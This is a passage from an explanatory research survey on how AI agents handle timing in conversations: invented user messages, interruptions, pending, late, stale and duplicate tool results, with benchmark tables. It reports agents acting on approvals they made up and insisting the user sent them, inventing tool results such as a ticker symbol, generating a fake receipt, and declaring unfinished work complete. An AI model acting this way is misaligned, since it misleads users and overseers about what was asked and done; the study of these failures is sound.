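Summaries might also cause these errors. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* explains that when a Codex conversation nearly fills the available space, the harness has the model summarise it, clears the transcript and starts again with the summary as the first message. If the summary listed a finished task as unfinished, the model might reasonably repeat it. Both explanations therefore predict more errors in long conversations, so users noticing them there doesn't favour either.

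### Messages the user never sent

In a second group of reports, the assistant mixes up who said what. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from January in Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors in it. When asked about this, Claude insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction.

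In the other case, a search for cheap flights, Claude asked whether to run the search again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that it would check those routes by hand.

Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026) blames the harness for labelling Claude's internal reasoning as user messages. In an update, Dwyer is less sure, because readers had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The errors also seemed to cluster in conversations close to the length limit.

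The LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes the problem in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Claude was checking on training runs in a loop, with nobody typing. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning "Human:" with instructions to change how it monitored the runs, then followed them. One commenter reported a similar case from late March. Claude had asked whether to commit some code, a subagent finished its work, and the next line was "Yes, please commit." Claude Code displayed that line with the symbol it uses for Claude's own text.

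That symbol suggests that the model wrote the line, which would make it a model fault. Language models can continue either side of a conversation, and role markers normally indicate whose turn it is. Another commenter suspects that Claude had misread or garbled those markers.

However, the harness may have made the mistake easier. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) found that 86.7% of the 17,305 events labelled "user" in 88 Claude Code threads were probably not typed by a person. Most of these events were tool results and text that Claude Code inserted. If a notice about a finished subagent arrives under the user role just after Claude has asked a question, it appears where the user's answer would normally be.

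Cursor users have seen the same error. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 offered a user options A, B and C. A timestamped message choosing B then appeared, and the agent acted on it, although the user hadn't sent it. Since Opus 4.7 made this mistake in two companies' harnesses, a fault in Claude Code alone can't explain all the cases.

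Cursor's staff confirmed two interacting bugs. The harness was sending the model notices that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the response was complete. The model was also copying labels such as "Human:" from its prompt into its output, where they looked like real user messages. If a model has just asked the user to choose and is then instructed to continue, it may have little left to write except the user's answer. A careful person still wouldn't invent that answer, so both the harness and the model seem to be at fault. Staff later wrote that newer versions had made the false interruption notices much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake messages.

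None of these reports includes a diagnosis from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has changed Claude Code's notices about finished background tasks to state that no human has provided any input, so that Claude doesn't act on approvals it has made up. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, found that newer versions of Claude Code also send some messages under the system role, which another program rejected. Using the system role could make it easier to tell the harness's messages from the user's. Neither change proves that the harness was the original cause, since better labels can also compensate for a model's mistakes.

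### What would identify the cause

The reports show that these errors happen, including with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than any model in the Netflix test. They can't show how often, because people write about striking failures and nobody counts the sessions that go well. Dwyer saw several errors in one day and then none for months. The reports also don't show whether the strongest models of December 2026 still make these mistakes.

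Finding the cause of a particular error requires the exact request the harness sent, the raw reply the model returned, and the text the user saw. A screenshot contains only the last of these.

| What the records show | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The request lacks the newest message or includes one the user withdrew | Harness |
| The request is correct, but the raw reply answers an older message | Model |
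| The raw reply answers the newest message, but the screen shows something else | Harness |
| The request is correct, but the raw reply includes a line written as if by the user | Model |
| The next request puts the model's invented line under the user role | Harness, in addition to the model |

The last row could explain Dwyer's first case. If Claude Code had saved Claude's invented instruction as a user message, Claude would have been reading the transcript correctly when it insisted that Dwyer had sent it.

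Replaying the request can show how often the model makes the mistake. A model's output varies, so one correct reply wouldn't rule out a problem, and a developer would need to send the identical request perhaps a hundred times. The developer could then remove one suspect item, such as a reply the user had stopped, and see whether the error became rarer. The replay would have to use the same model version and settings, and handle the model's earlier reasoning in the same way, since some systems keep it in the transcript and others delete it when the user writes again.

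Outsiders can rarely do any of this with a commercial product, and even the company may not have the data it needs. In the thread about the copied confirmation, Cursor's staff found nothing using the conversation's identifier, so they asked for the identifier of the individual reply. They could read the content only if the user had switched on data sharing, which the user's employer didn't allow.

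## What happens when a user writes while the model is still working?

Users often step in before an agent has finished. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 65% said they do so because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they asked for. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a README change, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, word for word.

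The effect of a message sent while the model is working depends partly on whether it arrives during the model's reasoning, between two actions, or while a tool call is pending. The harness may also delay the message. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message typed into Claude Code while tools are running reaches Claude when those calls finish, so it arrives between two actions. Pressing Escape stops the work immediately but doesn't undo file changes the agent has already made.

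### During the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take several minutes on a hard programming problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a correction arrives partway through. They altered some details of maths and programming problems with known answers, gave the model the altered version, and then sent a correction that restored the original problem.

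In one school problem, the ten best readers in each of four grades try an escape room, eight at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. The model first gets an altered version, with twelve students per grade and groups of six, and then a correction that restores the original numbers. A model that uses the correction should answer 225 minutes, while one that ignores it will answer 360.

The researchers first let the model finish reasoning and measured how long the reasoning was. They then cut the reasoning off at between 10% and 90% of that length, inserted the correction, and had the model continue. In the main experiments, they put the correction inside the model's turn, in the middle of its reasoning, with tags marking it as an update. A system prompt had already told the model to expect updates from the user and to use them.

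The maths ranged from school problems to AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, and the programming problems came from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, and the researchers also tested larger ones, such as GPT-OSS-120B. They used models with downloadable weights because companies' interfaces don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning while it is under way. To get around this with GPT-5.4-Mini, Wu and colleagues turned off its internal reasoning and had it write its working in its answer. It showed the same kinds of failure, but this is only weak evidence of how it handles interruptions when it reasons normally. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026.

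The models also solved the problems without interruption, which provided a baseline. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, and generally fell less when it came earlier. One reason may be that a model rereads its own reasoning as it continues, and a late correction has more of it to overturn. Memorised answers don't seem to have affected the results, since almost none of the models' answers matched those of the original problems when they were given only the altered ones.

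When corrections were inserted 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, where the model questions the update and continues with the old problem. In one programming task, the user corrects the range of scores that a jury can award, but the model questions the correction because the initial problem gave a different range. GPT-5 identified these cases and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50. GPT-OSS-20B showed very little self-doubt.

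A careful person who had read the system prompt would have accepted the update, so by that test the model is at fault. But a user's words don't ordinarily appear in the middle of a model's reasoning, so it would be reasonable to question how they got there.

The researchers therefore also tried a more familiar arrangement. They ended the reasoning early, added the correction as a new user message, and had the model start a new reply. The models did better with this than when the correction was inserted into their own turn with only a tag. When a sentence in the model's voice confirmed that the inserted correction came from the user, the models did slightly better than with the user message, which had no such sentence. A later section examines this prompting remedy.

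Some models struggled with the new turn for another reason, which complicates that comparison. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning and often broke the expected format after the user's message. Wu and colleagues counted any correct final answer, regardless of format, but Qwen3 and Magistral still scored relatively low.

Users also interrupt because they want an answer sooner. In experiments that cut the reasoning off completely, the models often continued it in the answer, which could become up to ten times longer than normal. In programming tasks, they wrote the rest of their reasoning as comments in the code. The reply therefore started sooner, but the user still had to wait for the solution.

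Wu and colleagues found that some models "panic" when asked only for a faster answer, meaning that they stop reasoning almost at once. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the harder tasks. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. When told to hurry, it repeated that number correctly in its answer but gave the final probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, in 52.8% of runs compared with 30.7%.

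### Between two actions

An agent that works on websites has another problem, because its earlier actions have changed things outside the transcript. A form it filled in or a filter it applied stays in place when the user asks for something else.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the system for managing a shop, and a map. They rewrote each task in three ways:

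- **Addition:** the first request leaves out a detail, and the user supplies it later.
- **Revision:** the first request contains a mistake, and the user corrects it.
- **Retraction:** the first request contains an extra condition, and the user drops it.

In each case, the first request and the later message together make up the original task, so the original answer still applies. The researchers ran the first request to the end and counted the agent's actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, added the user's message, and let the agent continue with the website as it was at that point.

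They tested six models from 2025. With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and about 55% within thirty. The other models also made most of their progress in the first ten actions. These are the percentages of tasks completed by the end, with the results of runs that never received the user's second message in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
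|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

(The percentages follow from the paper's counts of successful and failed runs. Two captions in its appendix swap the labels on those counts, but only the definition in the main text fits the other results.)

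None of the reported runs included the full request at the start. Opus's success rate was 13% without the missing detail and 55% when it received the detail late. If Opus would have completed 60% of the original tasks without an interruption, the delay lowered its success rate by about 5 points, but if it would have completed 80%, the drop was about 25 points. The benchmark therefore shows that these agents often fail after an interruption, but not how many of those failures the interruption caused.

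Zou and colleagues required every update to change the correct answer, yet Opus completed 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without receiving the retraction. Some of the retracted conditions probably made no difference. For example, a shopper might ask for the cheapest blue kettle and then drop the color requirement, when the cheapest kettle is blue anyway.

One example shows how an agent can understand a message and still fail. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, fills in a starting point and clicks "Go". The user then says the journey starts at Randyland, an art attraction in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and compares the times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and has the website recalculate the routes.

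Zou and colleagues also split the changes across three messages, mixing additions, revisions and retractions. Opus completed 5.5% of tasks with none of these messages, 21.2% after one, 36.4% after two and 41.8% after three. An increase was expected, because the request remained incomplete or wrong until the last message arrived. DeepSeek's rate fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third. The researchers suggest that the later update interfered with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

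Comparing one message with three is more useful, since the agent should end up with equivalent information either way. Opus scored 42% with three messages and 52% to 55% with one. DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Mistral also did worse with three, while Haiku and Sonnet scored about the same. This suggests that repeated changes can lower even a fairly strong model's score, although the first requests in the two experiments also differed.

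The timing of the message had less effect on Opus than on the reasoning models in the maths and programming tests. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the update came 20% of the way through its run, and between 55% and 57% when it came later. Sonnet's completion rate fell slightly, from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models suffer more from late interruptions, but their table appears to contain a copying error, since Haiku's results match DeepSeek's exactly on all five websites at three of the four timings. Until someone corrects the table, it's hard to say whether the weaker models follow this pattern.

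### While a tool call is pending

In *Invalid agent state leads to blocked call*, an undated thread on the forum of LiveKit, whose software runs voice agents, a developer describes an impatient user who asked another question before a slow tool call had returned its result. The transcript then contained a call without a result, and the model permanently stopped generating replies.

Someone replying in the thread added a delay to a tool and interrupted it, but their agent recovered. The developer eventually found that their own agent didn't recover because they had replaced LiveKit's connection to the model provider with a custom component. LiveKit's connections use a function that removes unfinished calls before sending the transcript, and the custom component didn't remove them.

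This was a harness fault. The model probably never received the user's question, because the unanswered call broke the pairing rule and the provider would have rejected the request. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes the same problem and a harness that works around it by supplying a temporary result.

Removing the unfinished call lets the conversation continue, but it also removes the evidence that the work is under way. If the user asks "have you found anything yet?", the model may start the same search again. Repeating a search only wastes time, but repeating a pending payment could be expensive.

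Controlled tests of how models behave in this situation are very rare. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only published test in which users ask about, reprioritise, withdraw and add tasks while tools are running. It covers voice agents, and there seems to be no equivalent for typed conversations. He, Zhao and colleagues compared it with eleven other voice-agent benchmarks, none of which includes a user who asks about progress or reprioritises tasks. Only one includes an added task, and only one a withdrawn task.

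In the main test, a simulated user makes five requests, and the tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds to return results. While some tools are still running, the user asks to hear one result first, withdraws a request or adds a sixth. In other conversations the user changes nothing, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Each condition has 20 cases, so each case accounts for 5 percentage points.

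The agents are all from 2026, and four of the five came out in May or later. This table gives the percentage of cases in which each agent obtained and announced every result that the user still wanted:

| Agent | No change | New priority | Task withdrawn | Task added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 55 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
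| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 80 | 68 | 74 | 59 |

The drop after the user adds a task slightly overstates the harm, because the agent then has six results to report instead of five. But when the user withdraws a task, only four remain, which should make the job easier, and still no agent did better than it had with five.

Agents often handled the new request but dropped the old ones. When the user added a request, Realtime 1.5, Grok and Gemini reported its result in every case, but Grok and Gemini reported all six results in only half. When the user withdrew a request, GPT Live left out the unwanted result in only 40% of cases, compared with 85% to 95% for the other agents.

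Changes of priority produced the widest differences between models. Realtime 1.5 gave the chosen result first in 95% of cases, Grok in 35% and Realtime 2 in 10%. The instructions may partly explain Realtime 2's low score, because they also told agents to report available results promptly. The two instructions would have conflicted if another tool finished before the prioritised one. This is less likely to explain Grok's score, because its interface needs all outstanding results before the agent can announce them, so the agent should have been able to put them in any order.

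Realtime 1.5 was the oldest agent in the test, but it coped best with changes overall. It waited for the result of each tool call before making the next, while the others ran several at once. Having fewer pending calls to track may have helped, though He and colleagues didn't test this. Making calls one at a time also slowed the agent down. A tool started an average of 37 seconds after the user's request, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the others.

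When users only asked how a task was going, the agents responded at least 92% of the time. That measure counts any reply, accurate or not, and some agents made things up. After a change of request, Grok and Gemini repeatedly invented results for other tools, sometimes before those tools had finished. This finding comes from a review of recordings by He and colleagues, who give no count. The user would have no reason to doubt an invented result until the agent reported the real one, if it ever did.

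### While the agent is speaking

Users also interrupt voice agents mid-sentence. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the interruption from the difficulty of the request. They gave four voice models the same new information either while the model was speaking or after it had finished. In a sample of 48 conversations, there were 92 failures with interruptions and 55 without.

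That suggests interruptions caused around 40% of the failures, but the true share may be smaller. Conversations were generally added to the benchmark because one of the models had failed on them, and some of those failures would have disappeared on a second attempt even with the interruption. This selection also lowers the overall scores. The four models passed between 16.5% and 48.5% of the 200 conversations.

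The failures resemble those in written tests. Sometimes the model acknowledged the new information but didn't use it, such as recommending a caffeinated drink after the user mentioned a limit on caffeine. In other cases it forgot an earlier instruction, or answered the interruption and abandoned the original request. Gemini 2.5 Flash's live version abandoned the original request in this way in 64 of the 200 conversations, compared with 16 for Grok's voice agent. These models date from 2025 or early 2026.

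Salimi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IHBench*, looked more closely at whether agents pick up where they left off. They wrote 45 customer-service conversations, with 428 interruptions in total, in which the agent has to work through fixed steps, such as confirming an identity and then booking an appointment. After each interruption, the model under test writes the next reply, and another model checks it against two to four criteria, all of which it must meet to pass. For example, the agent may have to accept a corrected email address and then return to the step it was on.

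Across 27 model configurations, the pass rate ranged from 39.5% to 70.4%. It also depended heavily on the kind of interruption, as these results for three models show:

| Interruption | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant detail or question | 76% | 82% | 75% |
| Unrelated request | 76% | 82% | 78% |
| Objection | 72% | 71% | 75% |
| Correction | 73% | 57% | 63% |
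| Request to skip ahead | 52% | 66% | 58% |
| "Mm-hm" or similar | 19% | 13% | 68% |

(GPT Realtime 2 ran at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. The figures for corrections are the least certain, because there were only 25 of them.)

The agents had the most trouble when the user interrupted without asking for anything. If a user murmurs "mm-hm" while the agent is explaining where to park, the agent should finish its sentence. Many models instead restarted the sentence, thanked the user for following along, or moved to a different step. This may be because models trained on orderly turns treat a murmur under the user role as a message that needs its own reply. But Gemini 2.5 Flash usually carried on correctly, so turn-based training doesn't make the mistake inevitable.

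IHBench has no uninterrupted versions of its conversations, so it can't show how much harm the interruptions did. It does make harness faults easier to tell from model faults. The transcript stops exactly where the user cut in, so the model has an accurate record of what the user heard. If the model then repeats itself or jumps to the wrong step, the harness didn't cause the error.

In a live conversation, that record may be wrong. A model can generate speech faster than the user hears it, so when the user interrupts, some of the audio may not have played. If the transcript contains the whole reply, the model has good reason to respond as if the user heard all of it. He and colleagues warn that this can make agents skip information.

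In one test, agents read out a report with five items while a simulated user either asked them to pause or interrupted with a question. The agents had instructions to resume afterwards. On average, they resumed after 74% of pauses but only 49% of questions, although they answered every question. GPT Live did best, resuming after all the pauses and 90% of the questions. GPT Realtime 2 resumed after 5% of pauses and never after a question, leaving out about four-fifths of the information.

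Realtime 2's result is surprising because it scored highest in IHBench for moving the task forward, and judges preferred its replies to GPT-4o Audio's 73% of the time. One possible explanation is that it recovers well when the transcript shows exactly where the user interrupted, but badly when the live interface records more than the user heard. But finishing a list and moving to the next step of a procedure are different tasks, and He and colleagues didn't examine what Realtime 2's transcript contained after each interruption.

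## What happens when tool results come late, out of order or twice?

In tests by He and colleagues, some voice agents announced results from tools that hadn't finished. Text models can make the same mistake while waiting for a slow tool, even when the transcript includes a message that the tool is still running.

### Waiting for a result

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models use the time while a tool runs. It took 358 tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as organising files, planning trips and trading shares, and combined them into 712 sets of two or three. The model received all the tasks in a set at once and could make one function call per turn. Each call first returned a notice that the function was still running. In the paper's examples, the real result arrived one turn later, labelled with its task. The steps within a task depended on each other,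 but the tasks were independent, so the model could work on one while waiting for another.

In one set, the user wants to buy 20 shares in a company called Alpha Tech and also wants a new folder. A correct run looks like this:

| Turn | Model's call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up Alpha Tech's ticker symbol | "Still running" |
| 2 | Open the workspace folder | "Still running", and the ticker, ALPH |
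| 3 | Look up the price of ALPH | "Still running", and confirmation that the folder is open |
| 4 | Create the new folder | "Still running", and the price, $1,320.45 |
| 5 | Buy 20 shares at $1,320.50 | "Still running", and confirmation of the new folder |
| 6 | None (the model declares everything complete) | |

At the second turn, one model made up the ticker "ATGL" and requested its price while the ticker lookup was still running. If ATGL belonged to another company, the user could have ended up with the wrong shares.

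In another run of the same set, the model tried to use the folder function to buy the shares. In a different set of three tasks, the model finished two and reported that everything was complete without starting the third, which was to comment on a post about ethics. Shi and colleagues found that models neglected tasks more often in sets of three than in sets of two, and that models with around 70 billion parameters almost never neglected one.

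A careful person would avoid all of these errors, because the notices are explicit and every call names its task, so the model is at fault by the test in the first section. But the prompt printed in the paper allows only two kinds of reply, a function call or a statement that everything is complete. If the only unfinished task is waiting for a result, the model has no approved way to wait. It could make a harmless extra call to fill the time, which the scoring mostly forgives, but the format may encourage it to guess.

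GPT-4.1 had the best overall score, completing 38.06% of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 32.44%, GPT-4o 31.74% and GPT-5 31.32%, while the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed 1.26%. A set counted only if every task in it was right, so these scores understate how often the models completed individual tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks. If its failures had fallen at random across the sets, it would have completed about 36% of the sets, close to its actual score.

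To see what the delay itself costs, the same sets have to run with immediate results. The paper gives enough figures to make this comparison for four open models:

| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 31.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |

The delay more than halved the three lowest scores, but Qwen2.5-72B lost only about a fifth of its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have lost about a quarter, falling from 42.6% to 32.4%. (The text attributes that drop to adding a third task, but the lower figure is Gemini's score on the whole benchmark, including the sets of two.)

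Shi and colleagues also varied the length of the delay. These are the percentages of sets that six of the models completed:

| Model | 0 or 1 turn, at random | Main test | 1 or 2 turns, at random | Always 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 34.4 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
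| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.3 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 20.7 |

Most models did worse when they had to wait longer, and DeepSeek's score fell by half between the main test and the two-turn delay. Qwen-Max's score rose from 25.6% to 30.8%, but something other than the delay probably lowered its main test score, because its score for choosing the right function was 86 in that test and between 95 and 97 in the other three. Without the main test, Qwen-Max also did best with the shortest delay, and GPT-4.1's lead disappears, because it and GPT-4o were within about a point of each other in all the other tests.

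With longer delays, all the tasks are also more often waiting at once. With two tasks and a two-turn delay, this happens as early as the third turn. Some of the drop may therefore come from a prompt that doesn't let the model wait.

How a harness represents an unfinished result could matter a great deal. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, found no clear loss of accuracy when GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol received stand-ins for unfinished results (described in the next section). *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), which covers 13 models, concludes that fabricated tool use is common in some of them but that the harness causes most of it.

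All the models in AsyncTool date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores can't show how well the strongest models of December 2026 wait.

### Results that arrive after things have changed

In AsyncTool, a late result was still correct when it arrived. That isn't always true when an agent divides its work among subagents, which are other model instances that each do part of the task. If one subagent reports that all the tests pass and another then cleans up the code, the report describes an older version of the code, but nothing in the transcript marks it as out of date.

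Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks around problems like this for *Async-RBench*, 25 for each of eight scenarios. They adapted the tasks from five existing benchmarks, which cover programming, desktop software and work in teams. In each task, a main agent gives parts of the work to subagents and keeps working while they run.

Subagents' finishing times normally vary from run to run, which makes it hard to compare agents. The researchers added a controller that holds each result back until the main agent reaches a chosen point, such as receiving an earlier report or writing a particular file. The controller releases one result at a time and usually lets the main agent reply up to four times before releasing the next. If the agent doesn't reach the chosen point within a time limit, the controller releases the result anyway. It adds no note about whether the result is current or what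 the agent should do with it.

An agent could handle a result badly and still complete the task, or handle it well and fail for some other reason. Zeng and colleagues therefore score the response to one chosen result in each task separately from success on the whole task. Half of the score is for the process, which has up to four parts:

- making the changes that the result requires
- preserving work that is still valid
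- avoiding prohibited changes
- checking the revised work

Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, and the process score P is the average score of the parts that apply. The outcome score Q, also from 0 to 1, measures whether the final work meets the requirements that follow from the result. The response score is 100 × (P + Q) / 2.

The paper works through an example in which GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's models, has to write a research proposal about generating images. A late result adds requirements for speed and memory use. Terra adds them, which earns 1, and keeps the original research goals, which earns another 1. It never properly checks the revised proposal, so that part earns 0. The task has no prohibited changes, so the process score is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 2/3. The final proposal meets all the requirements, so the outcome score is 1. The response score is:

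100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 83.3

An agent can earn some credit without using the result. If Terra had ignored the new requirements, kept the original goals and failed on the outcome, it would still have scored 16.7.

To measure this credit, the researchers replaced the responses of three agents with ones that the same model had written without seeing the result. These replacements scored between 3.7 and 16.1 on average, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 for the agents' normal responses. A program written specially for each result scored at least 96.4. The agents clearly used the results to some extent. Much better responses were possible, although the program had the advantage of knowing what the scoring required.

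The nine agents in the main test used models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most are from 2026, but none is among the strongest of December 2026. Each agent attempted every task three times. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall response score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash the lowest, 19.2. Scores varied much more between scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens | Average score | Best agent's score |
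|---|---|---|---|
| Slow subagent | An important result is late and fewer subagents can run at once | 60.7 | 85.9 |
| Wider scope | A result shows that the work has to cover more than planned | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Stale result | An older result arrives after a newer one has taken effect | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting results | Valid pieces of work support different conclusions | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| Late authority | The authoritative answer arrives after the agent has used a provisional one | 29.1 | 38.7 |
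| Partial result | Part of the answer arrives before the rest | 21.3 | 31.2 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent fails or declines its part of the work | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Duplicate result | The same result arrives again | 8.6 | 18.5 |

Some agents were good at one kind of problem and very bad at another. Qwen3.7 Plus scored 85.9 with slow subagents, the highest of any agent, but only 6.9 when a subagent failed.

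### An old offer after a new agreement

In one of the stale-result tasks, the agent has to negotiate the purchase of a cart of goods. It saves a new agreement at $42, and then an old offer arrives.

The offer may have been accurate when the subagent reported it, so checking whether it's genuine doesn't help. The agent has to work out that the offer came before the $42 agreement, even though it appears later in the transcript, and keep the agreement. If it relies on the order of the transcript, it will treat the offer as newer and restore the old terms.

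The newest message is the one to follow when a user says "make it Tuesday", but not when it is a stale tool result. A model that has learned to trust the latest message will therefore handle corrections well but mishandle stale results. It needs information about when each piece of information was true, which the transcript often doesn't record.

Sometimes an agent can tell from a result's content that it is out of date. In another task, an agent had to fix a security flaw in Bottle, a framework for building websites. One subagent rewrote the project's history, which gave every version of the code a new identifier. A test report then arrived with the old identifiers. The agent rightly ran its own check on the current code, because the old tests covered code that was no longer in use. The shopping offer would be easier to handle if it came with a date or a version number.

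A result can also become outdated with time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tests whether an agent reuses an earlier result or calls the tool again when the user returns later and asks, for example, whether a request has gone through.

Agents can also accept genuine tool results in the wrong context, and models differ greatly in how often they do, as Zhi, Zhang and colleagues found in *TRAP* (2026).

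### The same result twice

Duplicates produced the lowest scores in Async-RBench, with an average of 8.6, although they look like the easiest scenario. A repeated result contains nothing new, so the agent only has to recognise it and leave its work as it is.

The main reason may be that runs ended early, rather than that agents responded poorly. If an agent finishes before the chosen result arrives, it scores zero, the same as if it had received the result and done everything wrong. A duplicate can arrive only after the original, when the agent may already be close to finishing. An agent that ignored a duplicate would have a good chance of earning credit for preserving valid work, so an average of 8.6 suggests that many runs ended too soon. Zeng and colleagues accept that their score mixes early endings with bad responses. They also point out that each scenario uses different tasks, so the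 gaps between scenarios alone can't show which kind of result is hardest to handle.

In one recorded run, an agent building a scheduling app accepted a subagent's result, then received the same result again and recorded a second acceptance. The second acceptance did no harm in itself, and the record doesn't show the agent repeating any work. The harness had logged the second message as a replay, but the result it sent the agent didn't include that note. Including it would have made the agent's job much easier.

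A duplicate can cause harm if the agent acts on both copies. For example, a second report that an order is ready to send could lead to a second shipment. The agent may notice too late to undo the shipment, so the benchmark doesn't restore points when an agent reverses a prohibited action.

### One at a time or all together

A harness can avoid many of these situations by waiting until every subagent has stopped and then showing the main agent all the results at once. Zeng and colleagues compared this batched delivery with asynchronous delivery, in which results arrive one by one while the main agent works. Here they measured success on the whole task:

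| Agent | Batched | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| Average | 29.7% | 26.0% |

All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, though several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. Eight of the agents also processed more text in total. GPT-5.6 Terra's main agent processed twice as much, while its subagents processed about the same amount.

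Asynchronous delivery may not account for all of the average 3.7-point loss. The subagents ran separately in the two conditions, so they sometimes gave the main agent different results. The controller also timed the chosen results to arrive at awkward moments, which might make asynchronous delivery look worse than it would with natural timing. On the other hand, each task has only one scored result and leaves out overlapping problems, such as a stale report and a duplicate arriving together, which could easily happen in a long session with many subagents.

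In one run of a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer after receiving a report, while another subagent still had a set of plans that the task required. The harness then shut down that subagent, so the plans never arrived. In the paired run, which used batched delivery, the model received both sets of plans and passed. Qwen should have waited, but the harness made the mistake possible by letting the main agent finish while a subagent was still working.

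In another task, agents had to recover damaged database records from an encrypted log. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each succeeded in a run with batched delivery, where they decoded the log first. In the paired asynchronous runs, both opened the database before any report had arrived, then filled in records from assumptions. Their output listed all 11 records but gave one a value of 100 instead of 150. The agents failed because they hadn't looked at the log. Missing reports don't explain the error, since the subagents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either condition. The error resembles the invented ticker in AsyncTool, except that these agents could have found the right value themselves.

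Zeng and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in 106 asynchronous runs. The most common problem was unreliable checking, such as a test that printed a failure message but didn't register a failure. In one run, the agent couldn't find a receipt it needed, so it generated an image of one with invented details. These problems followed the arrival of results, but that doesn't prove the timing caused them. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every result raised their response scores by only about 3 points, as a later section discusses.

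### Actions that happen twice

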